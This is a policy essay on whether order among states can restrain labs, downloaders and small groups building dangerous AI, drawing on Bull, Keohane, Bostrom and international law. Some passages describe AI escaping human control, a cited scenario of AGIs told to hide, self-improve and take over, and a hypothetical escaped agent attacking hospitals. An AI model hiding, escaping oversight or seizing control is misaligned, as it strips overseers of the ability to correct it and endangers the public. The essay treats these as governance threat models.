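# Whether order among states can reach firms and individuals developing dangerous AI

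## How states restrain one another without a world government, and why private actors fall outside

The world's roughly two hundred states have no government above them to make laws for them all or to enforce the promises they make. Yet most states leave their neighbours' borders alone in most years, governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and rivals able to destroy each other have so far not done so. This pattern of restraint among states is called interstate order. It rests on treaties, diplomacy, reciprocity (answering like with like) and the balance of power.

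Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because companies build the most capable systems. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, need a great deal of compute. This is the computing power for training or running AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Some labs keep their models on servers they control. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run and alter. Labs, downloaders and terrorist cells are all private actors, meaning firms, groups or individuals that are not part of a state. Each operates on the territory of a host state.

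Dangerous AI means a system that can give real help to someone who wants a weapon that kills on a mass scale, such as a pathogen; carry out or enable cyberattacks large enough to disable a country's power, hospitals or payments; or escape human control, so that the people who run it can no longer correct it or switch it off. Weapons and cyberattacks usually require someone who intends harm, but a well-meaning lab could lose control of a system by mistake.

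### The Leviathan argument

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, Thomas Hobbes argued that people would live badly with no common power over them. Nobody could rely on a promise, everybody would have some reason to strike first, and even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. His remedy was for all of them to submit to one authority strong enough to punish any of them. The Leviathan argument extends this reasoning to claim that security from catastrophic harm requires concentrating power in one authority. For the whole world, that authority would be a global sovereign, able to make rules for every person and state and enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes that some advocates see such a government as the definitive solution to war and weapons of mass destruction, though modern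 proponents mostly favour gradual steps towards a world federation over dismantling the states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the argument to technology with his "vulnerable world", in which some invention makes mass destruction easy.

Hobbes made an exception for states in his account of the misery of life without a sovereign. Kings, he wrote, stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but because they protect their subjects' livelihoods this way, the misery of lone individuals does not follow. States are also less vulnerable than individuals, since they can keep watch at all times and a single attack rarely destroys them. Two modern accounts of order without a sovereign explain how states in this position can achieve more than an armed standoff.

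### Bull's society of states

Hedley Bull belonged to the English School, whose scholars hold that states form a thin society in which they recognise some common interests and accept some common rules. His book *The Anarchical Society* (1977) traces order among states to five institutions. He used "institutions" to mean habits and practices through which states realise common goals, more than organisations with offices and staff (Kerr, 2018, *Bull, Hedley (1932–1985)*).

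Under the balance of power, states arm or combine against any state that comes close to dominating the rest. International law gives them shared rules on matters such as territory, treaties and the use of force, so that each knows what to expect and what counts as a breach. Diplomacy lets governments exchange messages, gather information and bargain even when they detest each other. Through great-power management, the strongest states contain their own quarrels and use their power to settle or limit those of others. Even war serves order when states fight to enforce a rule or preserve the balance, and when they reserve to themselves the right to wage it. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, finds that Bull privileges the balance of power because he thinks it supplies the conditions in which the other four can work.

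All five presuppose that the actors are states. A company has no ambassador to expel and no territory to threaten. States don't form a coalition against a group of six people with a pathogen design, because the group wouldn't count as a power by the usual measures of land, armies and money.

Bull did consider private actors. *The Decline of the States System?*, a chapter of his 1977 book, examines the evidence that another form of political organisation would replace the states system by the end of the century. *The Death of Belonging?*, an article on national identity, sets out the five trends in his typology. One is the resurgence of private international violence, and the others are regional integration, the break-up of states, the rise of transnational institutions and the technological unification of the world. Together they might lead to what Bull called a new mediaevalism. In medieval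 Europe a ruler shared authority over the same land and people with the vassals below him and with the Pope and the Holy Roman Emperor above, and no layer was supreme. *Changing Times* (Wilson, 1998), a master's essay on alternatives to the balance of power, reports that Bull granted that a secular version was possible but doubted that it would be more orderly than the existing system. He also thought it unlikely that states would form a world government by consent.

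So Bull saw private violence as a possible sign that the states system was changing, and he had little confidence in the alternatives. This does not explain how states could restrain the people who commit it. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a chapter in a volume marking the book's fortieth anniversary, treats his handling of transnational dealings, which cross borders without passing through governments, as untenable today.

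### Keohane's self-interested cooperators

The American political scientist Robert Keohane reached a similar conclusion from harsher premises. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked whether economic cooperation could survive the decline of the United States, the dominant power that had set it up. Realists explain world politics by power and conflict, and assume that governments are rational egoists. Keohane accepted this assumption but argued that the Realists' pessimism does not follow from it.

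He starts with the prisoners' dilemma. A district attorney questions two accomplices separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days; if both confess, each serves a year; if only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. Two states that have promised each other not to build some weapon face the same kind of choice. T (temptation) is the payoff for cheating a partner who keeps the promise, R (reward) is the payoff when both keep it, and P (punishment) is the payoff when both cheat. A state that keeps the promise while the other cheats gets the lowest payoff.

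If the same players meet repeatedly, one who cheats gets the temptation payoff (T) once and then does worse in later rounds. Keohane drew on Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. This strategy can sustain cooperation among pure egoists if they care enough about the future.

How much is enough depends on whether anyone notices the cheating, and a little algebra makes the dependence exact. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if the player is impatient or may not be around for the next round. Let q be the chance, in each round, that the partner detects cheating. Suppose that a partner who detects it never cooperates again. The cheat gains T − R at once. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later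 round, and that stream of losses is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cooperation holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to

d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and cheating is always detected (q = 1), cooperation holds for any d of 0.5 or more, so even a player who values next year's welfare half as much as this year's will cooperate. When the chance of detection is one in ten, d must be at least about 0.91. When it is one in a hundred, d must be at least about 0.99, and few organisations of any kind are that patient. Keohane's illustrative payoffs (4, 3 and 2) give the same thresholds, because in both cases the gain from cheating for one round equals the loss from being punished for one round.

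The condition can also be used to find the chance of detection needed to make a given actor cooperate. Here are three invented examples, with rounds of a year. A state that is 99.9 per cent sure to survive the year, and values next year at 97 per cent of this one, will cooperate if the chance of detection is a little over 3 per cent. A start-up that values next year equally but has a one-in-five chance of failing within the year will cooperate if the chance is about 29 per cent. For a group that plans one attack and expects nothing afterwards, d is zero, so even certain detection would not be enough.

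Stakes matter as much as patience. If P equals R, the actor has nothing to lose, so the left side of the condition is zero and no amount of patience helps. If T rises from 5 to 50, as it might for an actor that expects an overwhelming advantage from developing a technology first, d has to reach 0.96 even when detection is certain.

International regimes, as Keohane calls them, make these conditions easier to meet. They are the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on some subject. Regimes supply information by providing standards for judging a government's conduct, meetings at which others can judge it, and often a secretariat whose figures all members can use. They also link issues to one another. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war treaty on trade, turned a discriminatory tariff from an isolated quarrel into a violation that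 justified retaliation and put other bargains at risk. Members enforce the rules themselves, and Keohane called this enforcement "neither swift nor certain". He still found a good deal of compliance, even where a government looking at one issue alone would have gained by cheating.

The algebra proves only that cooperation is possible. Endless mutual cheating is also stable, and which outcome occurs depends on history, trust and existing regimes. Keohane's cases come mostly from trade, money and oil among rich market economies, many of them allies. A country that loses a round on tariffs can retaliate in the next one, but a country hit by a catastrophic attack might not survive to retaliate.

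### What states have that private actors lack

States meet four conditions that this account of cooperation requires. First, there are few states. Keohane put the number in global negotiations at no more than about 150, many without a significant role, and noted that talks among the advanced industrial countries rarely depended on more than a few participants. Second, states last a long time. Keohane noted that "states rarely disappear", unlike firms, which go under when they ignore their costs. Third, states watch one another closely. Fourth, they can withhold benefits from one another, such as loans from the International Monetary Fund or a share of oil in an emergency.

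A frontier lab meets some of these conditions. Such labs are few, occupy known buildings, and have a great deal of money at stake. But a lab can fail or merge within a few years, outsiders see little of what it trains before release, and the threats it takes seriously come mainly from its host state, investors and customers. A foreign government can take almost nothing away from a lab that does no business there.

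Anonymous downloaders of an open-weight model fail nearly every test. Their number has no limit, nobody observes what they do on their own machines, and a government would not know whom to punish. With q close to zero, the condition fails at any realistic d. A good intelligence service may detect a small group bent on mass killing, but the group has no continuing relationship that anyone could threaten to end.

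Private actors can still be governed. Keohane remarked that if the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma belong to the Mafia, where an informer can expect to be killed on leaving prison, silence becomes the best choice for both. A lasting organisation with its own penalties can discipline its members without a state, but only if it knows who they are and they care about remaining members or staying alive.

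### Agreement between states and policing within them

A treaty binds the states that join it. Its obligations reach a company, or a person who downloads a model, only when a member state turns them into a domestic law, a licence or a prosecution. Keohane reported, for example, that Japanese fishermen generally complied with the convention on fishing in the North Pacific, which bound Japan rather than the fishermen themselves. A few international rules, such as those on piracy and war crimes, apply to individuals directly, but states still have to make the arrests.

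Restraining private actors through interstate order therefore takes two steps, agreement and policing, which talk of "an AI treaty" tends to run together. States must first promise each other, as equals, to prevent some kind of harm, and keep that promise. Each government must then find and stop the people on its territory who would cause the harm. The repeated game bears on agreement but has no direct bearing on policing, where the government is the stronger party, with courts and prisons, and the difficulty is identifying offenders.

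Two rival states that police their own territory well may still refuse to agree on anything. A government may also sign an agreement in good faith but lack the inspectors, technical staff or control of its own provinces to carry it out. Keohane listed this among the obstacles to cooperation and called it irresponsibility, meaning that a party makes commitments it may be unable to honour. A state that cannot or will not stop private actors on its territory from harming others is a safe haven, and the victims may not be able to tell whether the state is unable or unwilling to act.

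Because of that last uncertainty, poor policing of private actors can undermine otherwise sound agreements between states. Suppose a cheating state is accused in half of all rounds (q = 0.5). With the payoffs above, cooperation requires a d of about 0.67. If private actors on an honest state's soil do things that look like state cheating, so that it too is accused in a fraction f of rounds, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q − 2f). If f is 0.1, d must reach 0.77. If f is 0.25, d would have to be 1, and no state that discounts the future at all will cooperate. Forgiving every doubtful case does not solve the problem, because a state could then cheat through a front company.

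In Keohane's analysis, sovereignty works as a liability rule that leaves the victims of cross-border harm to bear the loss. International law works against this through due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states.

### Three escape routes and four answers

Dangerous AI can escape interstate order in three ways. A lab may build or deploy a system that its host state does not restrain, because the state doesn't know about it, is too weak to act or wants to stay ahead of its rivals. A developer may publish a model's weights, after which copies exist in many countries and no single government can recall them. A small group may gain a dangerous capability from a model it has stolen, downloaded or built, and use it before any state knows the group exists.

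There are four competing answers. Supporters of a global sovereign hold that only an authority with power over every person can close all three routes. Others would keep the states, have each police its own territory on behalf of the rest, and put pressure on any that become safe havens. A third group relies on transnational private governance, in which firms, industry bodies, insurers or standard setters make and enforce rules across borders, much as the Mafia keeps its members quiet without the help of the state. Supporters of defence accept that some private actors will get hold of dangerous AI, and would make their targets harder to hurt.

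## The case that only a global sovereign can reach everyone

### Easy nukes

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the fullest statement of the view that order among states cannot contain a danger that many private actors can create. In its central thought experiment, anyone can make an atomic bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

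In this alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons in 1933. He can't persuade his colleagues to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them. If the American government closes the physics departments, the students it throws out will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery. A government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but it would probably find the political will only after several cities had been destroyed, and people would hide supplies. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

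The argument requires only a very small number of destructive people. Bostrom assumes that any large population includes an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, whether out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than eight thousand in a world of eight billion. Because punishment does not deter them, the repeated game that keeps states to their agreements does not work on them.

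Even a weapon that is harder to make could destroy civilisation if a single use killed enough people. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people must work for a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

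### What Bostrom concludes

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

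Bostrom's default condition has three features. States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, including self-interest and the wish to destroy. There is no government above states, and Bostrom argues that there is also anarchy within them, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder.

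He considers other remedies first. He thinks stopping technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would help only a little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would take one user or thousands to devastate civilisation, so he spreads the probability evenly over several powers of ten, and halving the residual reduces it by only about a third of one power of ten.

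That leaves two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, which in Bostrom's most intensive version means watching everybody all the time. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. Some dangers require both. If a single misused pathogen could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger other states, as a failed state does when it shelters pirates, and somebody would have to compel it to act. Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait for a clear warning, because negotiations take decades, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within days of its publication.

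All this gives Bostrom a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and declines to judge whether they would be desirable on balance. He would also accept alternatives to a formal world state, such as powerful multilateral institutions or one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. The Leviathan argument goes further than Bostrom in its claim that a single authority is the only acceptable answer.

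### From bombs to AI

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal 2020) applies the hypothesis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. If unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, a great many people may be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal suggests that a large rise in the compute available to individuals could trigger this.

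Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that artificial superintelligence would be dangerous even if it never escaped human control. Such an AI, which would outperform people at almost any task, would speed up science for whoever had it. It could therefore help them find "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to use and immensely destructive. His example of a group that might use one is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than ten thousand recruits, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders made sarin and tried to bring about the apocalypse, but killed only dozens of people. A capable AI might supply the competence that such a group lacks. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier lab Anthropic, also worries about lone attackers. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most of them as disturbed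 and unpredictable, and thinks the unskilled ones might gain most from AI that makes killing easier.

The LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that the technical problem is solved. In its scenario, the first AGIs do what their owners tell them, and nobody uses them to stop others from building more, so the number of owners grows. Any owner could order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever does so first probably wins. The essay describes this as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. Keohane's route to cooperation would not work here because it depends on repeated rounds. The essay argues that a handful of governments with such systems might survive for a time. In its hopeful outcome, they declare a worldwide moratorium and use their AGI to enforce it, and a coalition able to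 do that would be close to a global sovereign.

Bostrom mentions AI mainly as a race between developers. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This race involves only firms and governments with ordinary motives, not members of the apocalyptic residual.

Few of these writers explicitly ask for a world state. Stephen Hawking came closer in a 2017 interview with *The Times*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising* reports that he wanted international action against AI and other global threats, and possibly a world government.

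### The arithmetic of numbers

Behind most of these arguments is a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe in a given year, and N the number of actors able to cause one. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table gives the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe under three assumptions, using an invented value of 0.1 per cent for p. In the second column, the actors are independent. In the third, each actor has the same average risk, but all of it falls in one bad year out of ten, when every actor's chance is 1 per cent. In the last, the actors are independent and police stop 99 of every 100 attempts.

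| Capable actors | Independent | Risk concentrated in bad years | Independent, with 99% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 9.5% |

Nielsen makes the same comparison without the figures, arguing that fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using their weapons but thousands of rogue actors could not. Even with only nine actors, if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that one will have happened reaches 50 per cent after 77 years.

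Nobody has measured p. Estimates differ widely even for the two Cold War superpowers, whose conduct historians know in detail. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts their chance of avoiding nuclear war below half, and other scholars who think the danger was always very low. The formula shows how risk grows with the number of actors if p stays constant, but not how high the risk is.

The calculation's weaker main assumption, of two, is that actors are independent, because actors copy one another, use the same tools and respond to the same crises. Allowing for this hardly changes the result for nine actors, but with a thousand it cuts the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 63 per cent to 10 (third column). The average number of catastrophes stays the same, but they now arrive together, about ten in a bad year. If one is enough to end civilisation, a 10 per cent yearly risk still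 makes that more likely than not within seven years. Bostrom expects attacks to be imitated, which would make later attacks more likely without changing the chance of the first.

The value of p may also depend on N. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that deterrence has strengthened as the number of nuclear states has grown, because any aggressor faces all the others. That could hold for states, which can be located and retaliated against, but it does little to deter an anonymous group.

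The assumption that all actors pose equal risk matters in a different way. Suppose 999 of the thousand actors are harmless and one has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The yearly risk is then 10 per cent, and finding and stopping that one actor would remove all of it. When actors are independent and their individual chances are small, the total risk depends on the sum of those chances, however they are distributed. A thousand careful laboratories may therefore add less danger than one cult. This favours selective policing over control of everybody, provided that the police can tell the cult from the laboratories in advance.

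### When nobody means harm

Having many actors can also turn honest mistakes into disasters. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the true value is negative, the most optimistic agent may still think it positive and take the step, deciding the outcome for everyone.

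Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. With twenty developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, even though none of them is reckless. In the paper's example, where the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it, four agents are enough for roughly even odds that one of them acts.

This calculation also assumes that developers err independently, but those who rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of twenty releases the model falls from 64 per cent to about 34 per cent. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer.

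The unilateralist's curse has remedies that need no sovereign. Agents can pool their evidence, vote, or demand a larger margin of safety because others are making the same decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the next February, which produced guidelines. But those scientists could identify one another, and they wanted to agree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when agents live in different countries, obeying national law only moves the curse from agents to states, since the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to permit it. One willing developer in one permissive state could therefore release an open-weight model.

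*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay criticizing the paper, argues that history does not support suppressing people who act alone. The paper itself concedes that much of what now counts as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. But it suggests that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies were perhaps too deferential to begin with. The objection is good against a general rule of conformity. It is weaker against stopping the release of something that nobody can take back and that might kill millions, because societies could survive most of the dissidents' failures.

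### One lax state

Economists call protection that is only as good as its worst part a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer described the idea in 1983 with an imaginary island where each citizen builds a stretch of the sea wall. If the lowest stretch is too low, everybody floods, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to international problems such as the eradication of smallpox, which would have failed if the virus had kept circulating in a single country.

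Policing against a pathogen that needs only one release is close to a pure weakest-link case. If each of two hundred states has a 99 per cent chance of policing its territory adequately, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 13 per cent. A safe haven matters less if nobody there can obtain a dangerous AI system, so AI is a pure weakest-link case only once the capability has spread everywhere.

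Weakest-link problems do not always call for compulsion. A citizen of Hirshleifer's island gains from raising his stretch of wall once the others have raised theirs, and the others gain from helping him if he can't afford it. Smallpox disappeared after 1977 through a campaign that the World Health Organization coordinated among sovereign states and that richer countries helped pay for. A state that can't police its territory may need money and training. The case for a sovereign rests on states that can police their territory but refuse to, and on the fact that policing, unlike eradication, never ends.

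### What a world state would leave unsolved

The arithmetic depends on the number of capable actors, which is partly a matter of policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even bitter rivals gain little if rogue actors obtain AI chips or model weights, and that great powers can prevent this through export controls and better security. States limited the spread of nuclear weapons in a similar way without a global sovereign, though the scarcity of uranium and plutonium helped. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation work for the fact that only nine states have the bomb, and he believes no private actor has ever had one. The argument fails if dangerous AI becomes as easy to make as the thought experiment's bomb of glass and batteries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that once powerful systems spread, more actors can do frontier research themselves,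 which makes a coordinated pause harder.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could not have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors. His earlier *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) sketches a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to make extinction near-inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. For instance, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. The friendlier the world is in this sense, the weaker the case for a global sovereign, but no one can yet say which hypothesis is closer to the truth.

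A world government would still need police in every territory. It could order a reluctant state to act, which solves the problem of agreement, but the police would still have to find the five people with the pathogen, and a change of government would not make that easier. The last column of the table shows how demanding the task is. Stopping 99 in 100 attempts reduces the yearly risk from a thousand actors to 1 per cent, but leaves it near 10 per cent for ten thousand. With a million actors, the police would have to stop all but one in 100,000 attempts to keep the risk at 1 per cent. These figures are the same whether the police answer to one government or to two hundred. A global sovereign would also start without control of the provinces that present governments do not control.

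There is also no obvious way to create a world state peacefully. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have called for some form of global governance of advanced AI, which is much less than a world state. The paper expresses doubt that even this is achievable while the United States and China are at odds. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, finds two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

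Bostrom grants that a world government would be a single point of failure: if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no rival left to show that things could be done better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a global government with no competitors, and with AI to help it entrench itself, could last for an extremely long time. A single authority deciding on each dangerous technology avoids the unilateralist's curse, but its mistakes apply everywhere at once. Its risk also accumulates over time. If a global sovereign has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance that it does so within a thousand years is 63 per cent, the same as the yearly risk from a thousand independent actors who each pose a 0.1 per cent risk. Supporters of a global sovereign therefore need to estimate how often such a government would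 go wrong and compare that with the risk from everyone else, which Bostrom's paper does not do.

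## The case that states can police private actors for one another

Nearly everything a private actor needs is on some state's territory. A lab needs staff, money, electricity and a data centre, and even a terrorist cell needs somewhere to work. Other states therefore don't have to find the lab or the cell themselves if they can get its host state to do so. The host state is identifiable, will keep dealing with other states for a long time and has trade to lose, so the repeated game that fails against an anonymous downloader may work against the government of the country where that person lives. On this view, interstate order reaches private actors indirectly, because each state is accountable to the others for what happens on its territory.

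### How states gave up private violence

For centuries governments licensed private violence abroad and took a share of the profits. The political scientist Janice Thomson traced how they came to suppress it in *Mercenaries, pirates, and sovereigns* (1994). *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of her book, recounts that until about 1900 states accepted mercenaries, armed merchant companies and other private fighters as part of the international order. The East India Company had its own army and navy and conducted its own diplomacy. Such companies sometimes fought the states that had chartered them. Governments also licensed privateers, private ships that attacked enemy shipping in wartime.

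Licensing privateers suited governments because private investors paid for the ships. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) dates the first English licences to 1243, when Henry III asked for half the profits in return. But the Crown could not easily call off its privateers. Sir Walter Raleigh went on looting after James I had made peace with Spain, and James eventually had him executed. Others turned to piracy when a war ended. In 1758 Britain encouraged attacks on neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, and so many privateers joined in that the insurer Lloyd's complained. The government responded by setting a minimum size for privateering vessels.

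Pirates also caused trouble with foreign rulers. The Mughal emperor asked the East India Company for protection from English-speaking pirates, and the company, which the pirates also attacked, demanded help from the Royal Navy. The pirates moved on to the Bahamas. Britain eventually offered them incentives to give up, reformed colonial law to close the markets for their plunder, and sent warships to destroy their bases. Foreign pressure had helped, though slowly, to make Britain police its own pirates.

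The ban on privateering came out of a bargain at the end of the Crimean War, more than six hundred years after the first English licences. Britain was willing to stop seizing enemy goods on neutral ships if other states would abolish privateering. Some of Britain's liberal elite found the practice repugnant, but the country also had an enormous seaborne trade to protect, and the United States could turn its large merchant fleet into raiders. Seven powers signed the Declaration of Paris in 1856 and dozens more joined later, though the ban applied only between states that had accepted it. The United States was the main holdout because it wanted to keep the option of raiding, and in 1861 the Confederacy licensed privateers against it. The historian Michael Crawford finds that Washington reversed its policy only under President Kennedy, about a century after the declaration, when it joined the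 1958 Convention on the High Seas.

In Thomson's account, states acted because private violence had unintended consequences. They first stopped using it themselves and then outlawed it for everyone. The order mattered, since governments that licensed raiders could hardly agree that all raiders were criminals. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, thinks Thomson puts too much weight on legality. He instead credits stronger navies, the shift from trade monopolies to trade between empires, and the growth of capitalism.

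On either account, states suppressed a profitable and well-armed industry without a global sovereign, and this is the best historical evidence that they could restrain AI developers. But they did so once their navies could do the privateers' work, and governments have no comparable substitute for frontier labs. Raiders also needed harbours and buyers for their prizes, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs neither.

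### When a lab's act counts as the state's

International law now has general rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted articles on state responsibility. Courts treat most of these articles as customary law, which grows out of states' consistent practice and binds states without a treaty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its officials, its agencies, and companies that its law empowers to exercise public authority, but not normally for the conduct of anyone else.

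Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Suppose that an AI agent built by a lab in one country shuts down hospitals in another. The attack is the host state's own act if its government told the lab to carry it out, but probably not if the government only funded the lab and bought its products. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but the Court did not hold the United States responsible for their abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

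Article 8 is even harder to apply to an agent that has escaped human control, because the host state did not control it either. The exception is an operation that the state ordered. If the agent went beyond its instructions, the Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it.

Under article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The Court did not treat the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as an act of the Iranian state. The occupation became one when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages. A government would likewise adopt the hospital attack if it took over the lab's access to the hospitals' networks and used it to extract concessions, but not if it only praised the lab.

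These rules leave most of what labs do outside the state's responsibility. They also depend on the victims knowing where the harm came from. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. A lab in one country might publish an open-weight model that someone in a second country alters and runs on rented servers in a third.

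### The duty to take reasonable care

Due diligence fills part of this gap, because it makes the state answer for its own failure to supervise the lab instead of for the lab's act. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let others use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set detailed rules for running the smelter. States hosting AI labs would owe one another a similar duty, but evidence would be harder to gather than it was at Trail, where everyone knew the smelter's location. Canada had also agreed to arbitrate, and international courts have no jurisdiction over a state that has not consented.

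A state must also have known about the danger, or had good reason to know. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It found Albania responsible in 1949 because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had given no warning. The Court would not presume knowledge just because a state controlled its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim cannot search another country for proof. A government could hardly plead ignorance of a huge data centre, especially if the lab had sent the government alarming test results, but it could plausibly say it knew nothing of six people altering a downloaded model in a flat.

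In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Court found that Serbia had not controlled the Bosnian Serb forces who carried out the genocide, so the killings were not Serbia's act. But Serbia had influence over those forces and did nothing to stop them, which broke its duty to prevent genocide. The Court explained that a state can meet this duty without succeeding, as long as it uses all means reasonably available to it, and that a state with more influence must do more. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and did not claim to cover every duty of prevention. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the United States or China would have to do far more than a government with no AI regulator, and a state too weak to act may become a safe haven without breaking any rule.

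In 2010 the Court ruled on a case closer to ordinary regulation, Argentina's complaint about a Finnish-owned pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank of the river the two countries share. It held that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, monitor private operators, and assess the likely effects on its neighbours before risky industrial work begins. For AI, this would mean testing a dangerous model before release and having inspectors follow up the results. A host state that did both would probably have met its duty even if the hospital attack still happened. However, the Court left the content of the assessment to each state, so weak tests could formally satisfy the rule.

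The International Law Commission's separate articles of 2001 on hazardous activities go further. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, and would require the host state to authorise such activities in advance and notify the countries at risk. They would suit frontier AI well, but they apply only to harm with physical consequences, and states have never turned them into a treaty. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm, and Britain has since said that state practice does not yet establish a binding rule.

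### Claims that come after the harm

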